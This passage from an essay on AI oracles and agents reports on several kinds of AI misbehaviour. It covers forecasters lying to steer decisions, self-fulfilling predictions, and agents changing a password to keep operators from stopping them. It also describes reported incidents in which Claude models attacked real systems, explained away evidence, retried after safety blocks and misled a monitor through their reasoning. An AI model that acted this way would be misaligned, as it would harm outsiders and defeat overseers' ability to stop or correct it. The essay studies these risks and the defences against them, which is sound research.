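Lying improves the forecaster's score because the second developer's result is easier to predict. The manager's chance of getting the project on time falls by half, and nobody can score the false forecast. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that the manager picks the best option this way.

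Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), found the same difficulty in markets that pay experts for improving on the previous forecast. Suppose the market gives developer A a 60% chance of success and developer B an 80% chance, and an expert knows that the right figures are 70% and 80%. The expert can't earn anything on B, because B's forecast is already correct. But by pretending that B is hopeless, the expert can get A hired and collect the reward for correcting A's figure.

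Their remedy is to choose at random some of the time. They proved that strict incentives for honesty are possible if and only if every available action has some chance of being the one taken. In their simplest scoring rule, the score for the chosen action a is

```
score = s / d_a
```

where s is the ordinary score and d_a is the probability of taking a. A rarely chosen action counts for more when it does come up. On average the two effects cancel, and the forecaster gains nothing by influencing the choice.

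The harm from occasionally taking a worse action depends on the action. Sending the drone instead of the van one time in a hundred would lower the parcel program's average score from 65 to 64.85. But if an action would cause $1 billion of damage, a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking it costs an average of $1 million per decision. As the chance shrinks, the possible payout grows without limit, because an action with a one-in-a-million chance needs a score a million times larger when it is taken. The decision-maker must also actually be willing to take the bad action, which Chen and colleagues admit is not credible even for a manager hiring a slow developer. Hudson adds that, in machine learning, very rare actions need a very large amount of training data. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still describes using such markets for real decisions as a hard problem.

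Hudson offers a remedy that doesn't require random bad choices. Two forecasters compete, and each one's final score is its own accuracy score minus the other's. The manager uses the more favourable forecast for each developer. If one forecaster gives the first developer 20% while the other honestly gives 50%, the manager still hires the first developer, and the liar's accuracy score is −0.92 against −0.69, a net loss of about 0.22. If both lie, either can gain 0.22 by telling the truth instead. Making the outcome easier to predict helps both equally, so neither benefits from steering the manager's choice.

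Hudson's experiment used a small simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Ordinary training made the model better at forecasting the outcomes of actions it had steered the user towards and worse at forecasting the outcomes of other actions. The user's results soon stopped improving, but when two forecasters competed, both accuracy and the user's results kept rising. The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities, and Hudson notes that nobody has yet tried the method outside a toy environment. The method also gives only weak incentives for honesty about actions that the user doesn't take.

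Premise 5 depends on when these incentives arise. A predictor trained on a fixed dataset and then frozen gets no score for its later forecasts, so it gains nothing by lying. An incentive to lie may arise if the builder keeps training it on the results of the agent's actions, which is also the obvious way to correct an off-the-shelf predictor's errors inside a loop. Hudson expects the incentive to appear if the model searches for forecasts that will score well, or if developers select the models that score best in deployment.

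Retraining can leave false forecasts in place even when nothing rewards them. If the predictor wrongly gives the courier a 0.50 chance, the program never sends the courier and never collects the data that would correct the figure. The program would soon discover a mistaken forecast of 0.99, because it would send the courier. The remaining errors are therefore mostly about actions the agent has learned to avoid.

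### Changing the goal

In the parcel example, a saboteur could make the dispatcher work against its customers by changing one line. An honest predictor will still answer the saboteur's questions, because they are also questions about what will happen, and more accurate answers make the sabotage more effective. A chatbot trained to refuse harmful requests offers some protection that a pure predictor lacks, so anyone building an agent on a predictor has to add that protection separately, for example with a guardrail or by controlling who can send queries.

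People do try to redirect general models in this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In these operations, people tried to use its Claude models for malicious ends in seven areas, including cyberattacks, surveillance and fraud. Claude is not a pure predictor, and we can't tell from these cases how many attempts went unnoticed. They do show that a company can watch for misuse when its model runs on its own servers, whereas someone with a copy of the weights can change the goal in private.

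### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

Anthropic published an assessment in September 2026 of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models were instructed to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. They were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. Anthropic found two kinds of misaligned behaviour: recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish the task, and biased reasoning, in which the models explained away evidence that the systems were real. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide what had happened. Its search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases of similar severity.

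The incidents support one part of the argument quite well, namely that a system pursuing only the goal somebody gave it can do serious damage, and may acquire accounts and passwords because they help it reach that goal.

These cases are much weaker evidence about honest oracles. Reinforcement learning had trained these models to act, whereas an oracle-based agent is built by putting a goalless predictor in a loop. An honest predictor also should not reason in a biased way, and a better estimate of whether the network was real might have prevented some of the harm, though perhaps not all of it. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise and attacked it. When Anthropic edited Claude Mythos 5's transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still took offensive actions, and it stopped only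 when the evidence was unambiguous. In an agent built around an honest oracle, accurate beliefs would similarly fail to prevent harm to outsiders if the utility function gave that harm no weight.

The models also did not fight to stay in operation, and some tried to stop the task. The incidents therefore provide no evidence for the password example, which depends on an agent that compares plans by their chance of success and finds that it is more likely to succeed if it prevents itself from being stopped.

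### Short tasks, caution and approval

Giving the agent a modest goal is not enough to remove these dangers, since the records job is modest and the program still changes the password. Builders can reduce the dangers more by giving the agent less time. At 1% a day, the chance that the operator stops a one-hour job is only about 0.04%, so changing the password to prevent a stop would gain about 0.04 points and lose 1, and the program leaves it alone without any extra term. But people also want agents for long jobs, and the incentive returns if an agent finds a way to avoid being stopped that loses fewer points than it gains.

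One kind of caution is risk aversion, but a risk-averse program would be more likely to change the password, because the operator is one of the main reasons the job might fail. Another kind is to penalise uncertain estimates, which makes the program less affected by the optimiser's curse, as in the comparison between the familiar and the strange plan. But the program must be able to identify which estimates are uncertain, and the most dangerous errors are those the predictor makes with high confidence.

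The most promising kind of caution is to treat the operator's decision to intervene as evidence that something has gone wrong. Suppose that whenever the operator would have stopped the job, carrying on would wipe records worth 500 points. The chance of this over the eight days is about 8%, so the password plan's score falls from 97 to about 58, well below the 90 for leaving the operator in control. This works only if the utility function counts the wiped records, or at least allows for the possibility that it has left out something the operator cares about. The builder then has to decide how much weight to give the operator's judgement, and if the weight is too low, the agent will choose the password plan again.

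Human approval would catch the password change if the reviewer saw it and understood its purpose, but approval is less reliable against a program that keeps trying. If a reviewer misses 1% of harmful plans and the program submits 100 reworded versions, there is about a 63% chance that at least one gets through, assuming the reviewer judges each independently. A rejection therefore has to either prevent further attempts or bring in another person. Anthropic saw a milder version of this problem when it tested whether its automatic blocks would have stopped Mythos 5. The model often responded to a block by attempting something similar, though the blocks usually caught that too.

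An agent's reasoning can also mislead its reviewers. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, itself a language model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the reasoning, in which Mythos 5 insisted that everything was a simulation. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. A human reviewer might be harder to persuade, but would still benefit from looking at the proposed actions before reading the agent's argument for them.

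An honest oracle is an advantage at this point because the reviewer can query it too. The reviewer can ask whether anyone will still be able to stop the program after the first step, and the oracle will answer accurately if it can. But the loop did not need to ask that question, so someone else has to think of it.

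## How an oracle can affect the world when nobody has built an agent

Premise 4 is about people who build an agent on purpose. But an oracle's answers also affect the world when people read and use them, and some answers could lead to an agent that nobody set out to build. An oracle could therefore be dangerous even if its owner would never write a loop to turn it into an agent.

### Plans that put the AI in charge

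Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* argues that a capable tool AI would often recommend its own conversion into an agent:

1. Someone asks the tool for the best realistic plan for a goal, using only the resources they control.
2. The best plan uses those resources as effectively as possible.
3. One of the resources is the AI itself, which may be more capable than anything else they have.
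4. So for almost any goal, the best plan is to turn the AI into an agent with that goal.

The plan need not openly call for turning the AI into an agent. It might do so as a side effect, or it might lead people to consult the AI constantly and always do what it recommends. The word "want" in the title is a little misleading, because the argument depends only on a list of plans ranked by how well they would work.

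Suppose a dispatcher checks a program's suggestions once an hour and gets 80% of parcels delivered on time. If the program controlled the bookings directly, it could react to traffic jams at once and reach 90%. A program that can propose any change to how the company works, and ranks changes by on-time deliveries, would therefore rank giving itself control above the present arrangement. It would never propose this if it could only choose between a van, a courier and a drone, however accurate its predictions were.

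In the comments, one person pointed out that Google Maps, asked the way to Tunbridge Wells, doesn't give the route to Timbuktu. Another objection was that a tool told to do something finite and then stop would not create an agent that keeps going. The reply was that the tool can stop after suggesting a plan, but the plan can still turn it into an agent. Google Maps is safe in this respect because it searches only for routes, but telling a tool to stop searching doesn't limit what the search can find. Armstrong's argument therefore depends on a tool that considers every kind of plan, including plans about itself, and scores them only by success.

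### Paperclips by tomorrow

Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* tells a story about a model that only predicts text. It has no memory between queries and no goals, and it can do the equivalent of about ten seconds of human thought at a time. A user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model recommends buying them online. The user asks for a better way. This time the model returns a short script that does three things:

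1. It asks the model for a list of ideas.
2. For each idea, it asks a fresh copy of the model for code that would carry it out.
3. It runs the code.

The user reads the script, understands it and decides not to run it. Veedrac then imagines what might have happened if the user had run it. The script might have crashed or ordered far too many paperclips. But one copy might have detected poor coordination among the copies and written code to give later copies the time remaining. Other copies might have rewritten the main program, spread it to more computers and started a shared database, until the best-organised branch shut down the rest. The model doesn't become more intelligent during this process, because only the programs around it develop.

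Veedrac attributes the problem to the quality of the answer, not to a hidden goal. The script is an effective way to get paperclips, so a model good enough at answering questions may find it. If the user forbids the model from calling itself, it can recommend getting another model and giving that one the same job.

Armstrong's tool searches through plans, but Veedrac's model doesn't. The story instead assumes that a model trained on ordinary text will, when asked for something better, give an answer far better than any it was trained to give. This is doubtful for a pure predictor, which returns what somebody would probably write next. For someone who needs paperclips, that would probably be advice to buy them. But people now write a great deal about using AI agents, so a predictor might suggest the first script simply by imitating common advice. The later stages of the story would still need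 a much more capable model.

Someone also has to run the script. Veedrac accepts that refusing to run it is easy here, and would be much harder if an agent had chosen its words to persuade someone to run it. The more realistic danger is that a user runs the code without reading it, or reads it without realising that it creates an agent. A company can protect itself by running suggested code on a machine with no connection to the model or the internet.

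### Power and difficult goals

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* paraphrases a conversation with John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, about a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Wentworth expects most of the plans that work to involve acquiring resources and to rely on something that chooses actions for their results, since both help with nearly any difficult goal. Most of these plans would also be bad for people, because describing a plan that respects human values takes much more information than describing one that merely works. Someone who asks an honest oracle for 100 plans should therefore not expect half of them to be acceptable.

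Each extra bit of information in a description halves the share of plans that fit it by chance. If respecting human values takes 30 extra bits, only about one working plan in a billion does so.

This calculation assumes that the oracle picks at random among the plans that work. A model trained on medical papers would propose plans like those of medical researchers, who assume that patients must consent, so the training data would supply many of the 30 bits. This protection weakens as goals get harder. If no plan of the kind people write down would work, the oracle's owner has to search among less familiar plans, where Wentworth's worry is more reasonable.

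A commenter, apparently the AI researcher Richard Ngo, asked which goals the claim applies to. The argument has the same structure if "cure cancer" is replaced with "win a chess game against a grandmaster", yet chess programs win without acquiring anything. The commenter guessed that the argument also fails for the Riemann hypothesis. The computer-checked proof by Alpöge and Claude, which Williams reported in November 2026, supports that guess, since finding it apparently required only work on a computer. It is less clear whether the argument holds for founding a billion-dollar company or curing cancer, and the discussion didn't settle at what point goals become dangerous.

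Another commenter showed that chess is safe only if the answer has to be a chess move. A program free to propose any plan for winning might recommend asking the grandmaster about a recent trip to Madrid. The grandmaster would realise that the player knew about an affair, and would lose on purpose. Safety therefore depends on the range of permitted answers, which an oracle's owner can control, as well as on the difficulty of the goal.

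### When people carry out the answers

Even an ordinary answer has effects once someone acts on it. One commenter on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 post that announced the Scientist AI proposal, wrote that a system is an agent if you plan to act on its advice in any way. Another replied that whether a system is an agent depends on how developers train it, not on how people use it.

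A later reply gave a better reason to reject the objection. An agent is worrying because its outputs are selected to cause certain outcomes even if people try to prevent them, so the outputs have to depend on how people will respond. An honest oracle selects its answers by a standard such as truth, which doesn't depend on how people will respond.

Suppose a manager at the parcel company asks for the van's chance of arriving by noon, which is 0.70, and will send the courier, whose chance is 0.85, if the answer is below some threshold. If the threshold is 0.75, the true answer of 0.70 gets the courier sent. If the threshold is 0.65, an honest oracle still answers 0.70, and the manager sends the van. A system that selected its answers to get parcels delivered would instead answer 0.60, because that false answer gets the courier sent. The manager acts on both systems' answers, but only the second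 system's answer depends on the threshold.

So an oracle does not become an agent just because someone acts on its answer. But suppose the manager asks a different question: "What should I tell the night dispatcher to give the parcel the best chance of arriving on time?" The night dispatcher also uses a threshold of 0.65, so a correct answer is "Say that the van has a 60% chance." The oracle has answered the manager truthfully, but the statement it recommends is a lie chosen for its effect on the dispatcher. Its answer would change if the dispatcher's threshold did.

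The reply is therefore right about questions of fact, but not about questions whose correct answer depends on what will happen when somebody uses that answer. In such cases the goal comes from the person asking, who can still refuse to act on the answer. The manager can easily see that this answer is a lie. One commenter described a harder case, in which an owner asks what code to put into a robot and then installs whatever the oracle returns. If the owner can't tell what the code will do, being able to refuse it helps much less.

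### Forecasts that change what they predict

The van's chance of arriving did not depend on what anyone said about it. A prediction is performative if making it changes how likely the predicted event is. The term comes from *Performative Prediction* (2020). *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that this change can make a prediction come true or fail.

The effect doesn't require a capable predictor. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes an experiment in which 201 people repeatedly chose between one box and two while an AI predicted their choices. The AI followed a fixed policy. When it always predicted two boxes, people chose two boxes more often, so its accuracy rose. When it always predicted one box, its accuracy stayed about the same. An observer who saw only the rising accuracy could easily have concluded that the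 AI was improving.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, so the chance of a run depends on it:

```
f(p) = p − 1.5 · (p − 0.1) · (p − 0.6) · (p − 0.9)
```

Here p is the published forecast and f(p) is the chance of a run once people have read it. A forecast is self-consistent if f(p) = p. Forecasts of 10% and 90% are both self-consistent and stable. If the newspaper publishes 10%, most people stay calm and the chance is 10%, and if it publishes 90%, many people panic and the chance is 90%. A forecast of 60% is also self-consistent but unstable, because the chance is lower than the forecast if the newspaper publishes slightly less than 60%, and higher than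 the forecast if it publishes slightly more.

If we ask for a forecast that will still be true after publication, the oracle must therefore choose between a probably quiet week and a probable bank run. Suppose it accounts for its own influence and picks the forecast with the highest expected logarithmic score, the rule from the example of hiring developers.

| Published forecast | Chance of a run afterwards | Expected score |
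|---|---|---|
| 6% | 9% | −0.30 |
| 10% | 10% | −0.33 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.67 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.33 |
| 97% | 94% | −0.25 |

The two reliable self-consistent forecasts score equally. But exaggerating either one makes the outcome more predictable, and exaggerating the higher one does so more. The best forecast is about 97%, which makes a bank run 94% likely. The oracle has no preference about the bank, but it steers events towards a run because runs are easier to predict under these conditions.

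Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper scoring rule, not just the logarithmic score, has cases in which the best-scoring forecast is not self-consistent, even though a self-consistent one exists. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

They also describe training methods that avoid the problem. The trainer holds the outcome fixed while adjusting the forecast towards it, then publishes the new forecast and repeats. If the newspaper first forecasts a 30% chance of a run, the actual chance is about 25%, which becomes the next forecast, and the forecasts eventually settle at 10%. If it starts at 70%, they settle at 90%. The starting point still greatly affects the bank's customers, but the method doesn't select it for that effect.

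The oracle's record would not reveal which kind of training it had. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape outcomes while its predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. A long record of accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an oracle hasn't been steering events. To check for steering, its owner would also have to ask what would have happened after a different forecast.

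Abram Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a story from October 2019, explores how such steering might arise. A company has a machine that can predict almost anything. An intern worries that it will have to choose between several self-fulfilling predictions. A mathematician answers that the machine only moves its outputs closer to what has already happened, without planning for future rewards, so it might cycle through predictions without ever settling on a self-fulfilling one. An economist compares the machine's internal parts to traders in a prediction market, who can profit from an unexpected event by causing it.

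Simple arithmetic supports the economist's worry. Suppose most of the machine gives an event a 2% chance, while one part gives it 90% and can bring it about by influencing the published answer. If the event happens, that part's logarithmic score is higher than the others' by ln(0.90/0.02), or about 3.8. If it doesn't happen, even a part that gave it no chance outscores them by only 0.02. But this requires parts that compete for influence and can exploit the effects of the machine's answers, which ordinary training may never produce. Demski doesn't endorse any one character's view, and the story is more useful as a list of possibilities than as a forecast.

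### Scoring only the unread answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a way to remove the incentive to steer. Their counterfactual oracle receives a score only when nobody reads its answer:

1. The oracle gives its answer.
2. Usually, the system gives the oracle a reward of zero and shuts it down, and people then read the answer.
3. On rare, random occasions, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens, and scores the answer automatically.

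In symbols, the reward is

```
R = I_E · S(F, o)
```

where o is the answer, F is the quantity it predicts, S is a proper scoring rule, and I_E is 1 if the system hides the answer and 0 otherwise. A manipulative answer achieves nothing when nobody reads it and earns nothing when somebody does. The oracle gets the highest expected reward by predicting what will happen if its answer stays hidden.

The drawback is that a counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, so the prediction can be wrong once people do read it. Suppose the bank has a 5% chance of a run if the newspaper publishes nothing. The oracle answers 5%, and publishing that figure raises the chance to about 9%. Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same gap when they trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. After a published forecast, a company earned 70% of what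 it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the forecast. A company on course to earn 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6, and only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true once published. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones.

The method also works only for questions that somebody can settle while the oracle's answer is hidden. To ask whether a medical treatment will work, the owner must be willing to test the treatment without knowing what the oracle said. The owner must also not ask a second oracle the same question when the first oracle's answer is hidden. If the first oracle anticipates this, it will predict a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer, rather than a world without forecasts.

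Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects to the whole approach. Anyone who reads the answer knows that the assumption behind it is false, and people consult oracles precisely because they want the answer to influence them. Heitzig wants to remove the oracle's choice between self-consistent answers without removing its influence. The oracle would report a set of probabilities instead of a single one. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result if readers settled on any part of it. Heitzig proves that there is always a smallest such set, so the oracle can report that one without having to choose between answers.

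In a version for simple questions, the set is an interval from the chance without a forecast to the self-consistent value that repeated forecasting would reach from there, provided that readers' reactions are reasonably regular. For the bank, that would be 5% to 10%. This range omits the possibility of a self-fulfilling panic, which might matter to someone wording a press release. A variant that includes every self-consistent forecast would have to stretch from 5% to at least 90%, which is fairer but much less useful. Set-valued forecasts are also hard to reward with a proper scoring rule, so developers could not simply train an oracle to produce them.

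None of this matters for a question about tomorrow's weather, because rain doesn't depend on the forecast. For elections, markets and bank runs, the counterfactual oracle gives up some accuracy but has no incentive to influence the outcome. That tradeoff seems worthwhile when the oracle is very capable and has many readers.

### Choosing how to think

Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* locates the danger earlier, in how an oracle finds an answer. A superintelligent oracle has to decide what information to collect, how to condense it, which methods to try, and perhaps how to improve its own code. Very few of the possible choices lead to a good answer, so something in the system has to pick them out. *Dreams of Friendliness* suggests that people overlook this because answering feels effortless. Someone who says "7:30" when asked the time doesn't seem to have a goal, but they wanted to answer,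 knew how to find out, and looked at a watch they had bought for the purpose.

Yudkowsky also rejects the easy remedy of giving the oracle the goal of affecting nothing except through its answers. Even a spinning hard drive slightly moves things outside the room, and small disturbances can have large consequences later. Nothing the oracle does can satisfy this goal, so the goal gives it no guidance. Yudkowsky argues that specifying a safe oracle is a large technical problem in its own right, but he doesn't say that a safe oracle is impossible.

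The usual reply is that a system can choose how to think without choosing what happens in the outside world. A program that proves theorems must decide which intermediate result to try next. It can compare the candidates by how likely each is to lead to a proof within the remaining computing time, without considering electricity supplies or the program's owner. In a related proposal, Bengio and colleagues would put any agency that creative thought requires into explicit code outside the predictor, where people can inspect it and the predictor can check what it does.

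Whether the reply succeeds depends on the options available to the oracle. Suppose an oracle has a 0.60 probability of answering a hard question correctly by one method, 0.75 by another, and 0.95 if it first obtains more computers. Choosing between the first two methods is harmless, but the third option makes the same goal of answering correctly a reason to acquire resources. The fixed limits on time and hardware in Bostrom's 2005 proposal would rule out that option, but they would also worsen answers to questions that need new evidence.

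A programmer can enforce such limits in code that chooses from a written list of methods. Enforcing them is harder if the oracle can rewrite its own code, as Yudkowsky expected, or if it learned its methods during training. Its internal choices might then take account of the outside world. For example, an oracle might report less confidence than it has because uncertain answers tend to get it more computing time. The owner could test for this by changing how much extra time uncertain answers receive and checking whether the reported confidence changes too, much as the manager's threshold exposed the dishonest forecaster. But such a test only finds a goal that training has already produced, so it would be better to train the oracle in a way that does not encourage such a goal.

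## Scientist AI: a predictor without goals, and the agent planned on top of it

Scientist AI is an attempt to train a powerful oracle that never acquires a goal. It is the most developed project of its kind, and is led by Yoshua Bengio, scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal. If it succeeds, it will produce the honest, goalless component that premise 5 assumes. Bengio also intends to build an agent on top of that component, so he accepts premise 2 and hopes to show that premise 5 is false for at least one design.

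### The 2025 proposal

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a system that combines a world model, which generates theories that could explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Suppose two theories explain a drug's early trials equally well, but one gives the drug a 90% chance of working and the other gives it 10%. The system should answer 50% instead of confidently relying on one theory.

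Bengio and co-authors foresaw three uses for Scientist AI: helping scientists, checking the actions that less trustworthy agents propose, and helping researchers build more intelligent AI safely. The checking role would have made the oracle part of a larger agentic system from the start. They also expected Scientist AI to become safer with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution and more computation brings the system closer to that solution.

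*The Scientist AI*, an overview for general readers by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, divides agency into three parts. Affordances are the actions open to a system, goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others, and intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. LawZero wants a system with as much intelligence as possible, few affordances and no goals. But Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that a scaffold can easily give goals to a language model that has none as a predictor. A scaffold can also supply affordances, so whoever deploys the oracle has a lot of influence over both its goals and its affordances.

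### What somebody said and what is true

A language model trained on ordinary text learns what people tend to write, including lies, sales talk and pleas for survival. Bengio and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, would change the format of the training data so that a predictor can learn from such text without imitating it. Every record takes one of two forms:

- A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that somebody ran, or a proven statement.
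- A communication act records that a named source said something, along with where and when.

Most ordinary text is recorded as a communication act. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company stating that its product is safe. The record contains only the fact that the company made the statement, so the predictor treats the product's safety as an open question.

Some invented numbers show how the predictor should treat the company's statement. Suppose 80% of similar products are safe, and companies claim safety for 95% of safe products and 80% of unsafe ones. The statement then raises the probability of safety only from 0.80 to 0.83. If an independent laboratory that reports faults in 5% of safe products and 60% of unsafe ones then reports a fault in this one, the probability falls to 0.28. A thousand websites that copy the company's press release change almost nothing,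 because they would have copied it whether or not the product was safe.

This calculation is a small example of a Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from combining prior assumptions with evidence. The training target is the posterior for every question the predictor can take:

```
P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)
```

Here y is the statement in question, x is any accompanying context, and D_n is the dataset of n records. P_0 is the prior, which gives more weight to causal explanations with shorter descriptions. The training objective reaches zero only if the predictor matches P_n on every query. Nobody can calculate P_n exactly for a dataset of this size, so a neural network has to approximate it.

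A second model, the Explainer, helps with the approximation by proposing unobserved statements that might account for a record. When a source makes a claim, the Explainer must include that claim among them. If a company says its product is safe, the predictor then has to estimate whether the product is safe, as well as whether the company would say so. The Explainer can also improve answers after training. If someone asks whether a van will arrive by noon, the Explainer might propose "the bridge is closed". Suppose the predictor estimates a 0.3 probability that the bridge is closed, and a probability that the van arrives by noon of 0.2 if it is closed and 0.9 if it is open. The combined answer is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.69, and the user can inspect the intermediate steps.

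Fornasiere and colleagues call this second part the generator and don't require it to be trustworthy, because the predictor evaluates whatever it proposes. The generator could still mislead by omission, for example by never proposing that the bridge might be closed.

The most doubtful step is generalizing from verified facts to questions about people. Verified facts come mainly from theorems, computer programs and scientific data, whereas the evidence on intentions, politics or harm is almost entirely what people said. The predictor must learn from verified facts what it means to ask whether something is true, then apply this to questions about people. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, Bengio said that a failure here would show up as uncertainty, with probabilities far from 0 and 1.

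That failure would be fairly safe. It would be worse if the factual format came to mean "what a careful expert would say", because the predictor would then give confident answers that are wrong wherever experts are wrong. Bengio and colleagues argue that this meaning would explain the whole body of data less well, but they treat this as an assumption that developers need to test. One of their tests checks whether answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation. A predictor of expert opinion would pass that test, so their proposal to compare answers to factual questions with answers to questions about what people say looks more informative.

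### Training without a stake in the outcome

The data format doesn't stop a predictor from learning to steer events, so the design also requires consequence-invariant training. Nothing in the training process may reward or select a predictor for what happens when people use its answers. This rule covers the training objective, the weight updates, and the choice between saved versions.

Suppose two versions of the newspaper's bank forecaster fit the historical records equally well, but version B's forecasts come true more often in trial use. This rule forbids developers from keeping B for that reason, as most would, because B may have done better by causing bank runs that were easy to predict. Developers can still add the events of the trial to a larger dataset for a later training run, as records to explain. The rule also forbids a company from keeping whichever version its customers like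 best.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version, which swaps futures that are equally likely under the prior. If such a swap would change how the training process treats a predictor, the process favours one future over another. Their example is a marker that moves left or right along a number line. The probability that it moves right equals the predictor's published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every forecast in that range is correct.

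A predictor with a hidden goal of bringing the marker to +5 could forecast 3/4 whenever the marker is to the left of +5 and 1/4 whenever it is to the right, and measuring its accuracy would not expose the goal. But left and right are mirror images in this example, so a consequence-invariant predictor that forecasts 3/4 at position 3 must forecast 1/4 at position −3, and it must forecast 1/2 at 0. It therefore can't pull the marker towards +5 from every position. It could still pull the marker towards 0, because that goal is its own mirror image.

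The paper acknowledges this gap and says that the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist in the real world, which it doesn't analyse. Few real outcomes have an obvious mirror image with equal prior probability, so the informal rule about rewards and selection probably matters more in practice. That rule is also easier to check, because an auditor can read the training code.

### The scaffold and the guardrail

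The predictor doesn't decide what reaches the user. A scaffold turns each request into queries and checks the proposed output with a guardrail. The guardrail is the same predictor answering a different question, namely how much more likely a specified harm H becomes if the system releases the output than if it withholds it:

```
Δ = logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | withhold)
logit p = ln(p / (1 − p))
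```

The logit, or log-odds, is another way to express a probability. If Δ reaches a threshold α, the system withholds the output. Here are three cases with α set to 1.

| Chance of harm if withheld | Chance of harm if released | Δ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 2.31 | Withhold |
| 10% | 11% | 0.11 | Release |
| 10% | 20% | 0.81 | Release |

Using log-odds makes the guardrail very sensitive to rare harms and much less sensitive to harms that are already fairly likely. With this threshold, it blocks an output that adds 0.9 percentage points of risk but releases one that adds ten. The paper leaves the choice of α to the designers, who could also limit the total probability of harm.

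Small increases can also accumulate. If 100 releases each raised the log-odds of a harm by 0.05, and the increases added up, its probability would rise from 0.1% to 13%. Bengio and colleagues must therefore also assume that a whole series of guarded answers would be safe if the exact posterior supplied them. They suggest a budget for total risk as one way to make this true.

Withholding an output must also be safe. It usually is for an oracle, but a self-driving taxi on a motorway can't safely stop issuing commands, so an agent needs a safe fallback. When the estimate of harm is a range, Heitzig suggests that the guardrail compare the top of the range with the threshold, and that the system then deploy the output, abstain or defer the decision.

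### The safety theorem

Training starts with a randomly initialised network, which is useless but almost certainly harmless. If the extra assumption holds, a perfect copy of the posterior should be safe behind its guardrail. The paper's main theorem is about the possibility that training passes through a dangerous predictor between these two points, or stops at one.

A predictor counts as dangerous if using it, even with the guardrail on, would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit. The theorem states that at every step of training

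```
chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R
```

Before training, the share of randomly initialised predictors that are dangerous may vary with their training loss (their error on the training objective). R is the highest share at any level of loss, counting predictors with roughly the same loss together. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies the share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

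The proof takes only a few lines if C is finite, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. The case for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. The paper's example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could seriously harm 100 users, each through 100 risky replies. The guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 replies in the dangerous direction. If 1% of predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all of them is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

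Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only as an illustration, and it depends almost entirely on assuming that errors are independent. Suppose one predictor in 1,000 has wrongly learned that flattery never harms vulnerable people. It might misjudge all 10,000 replies for that one reason, so R would be about one in 1,000. Neural networks use the same internal features for many different queries, which makes shared mistakes quite plausible. The design works against such mistakes by requiring a minimum share of training questions to be about harm. But Bengio and colleagues concede in the appendix that the argument for rarity can fail if harmful errors lie in directions where the loss hardly changes.

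The argument that C is small relies on consequence-invariant training. This training gives no signal towards dangerous predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. This is the theorem's main advantage over arguments about agents trained by reinforcement learning, where outcomes in the world directly determine the reward.

Nobody can calculate C or R in practice. Researchers could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones at each level of loss. Finding many would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. A weaker result does not depend on the claim about C. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, and the system becomes as safe as the posterior would be behind the same guardrail.

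### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers only dangers that come from hidden goals in the predictor. The paper sets aside misuse, honest mistakes, agents built from the predictor, hostile queries, groups of interacting predictors, and rigged data. The theorem also doesn't cover harms that the posterior would not predict, because the definition of a dangerous predictor relies on the posterior's own estimates.

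The abstract ends with the caveat that the guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system". In the records job, for example, the theorem gives some reason to trust the predictor's estimates, but not the loop that changes the password based on them. The paper thus supports premise 5's claim that a component can lack goals, but does not address the premise's claim about the agent's dangers.

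### The agent planned on top of the predictor

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said he had put too much emphasis on the non-agentic side of the work, given that the world is demanding agents. After a guardrail, the next step in his programme is an agent with the same kind of safety guarantee. For each action, the agent would ask the predictor for

```
P(user's goal achieved AND safety goal achieved | context, do(a))
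```

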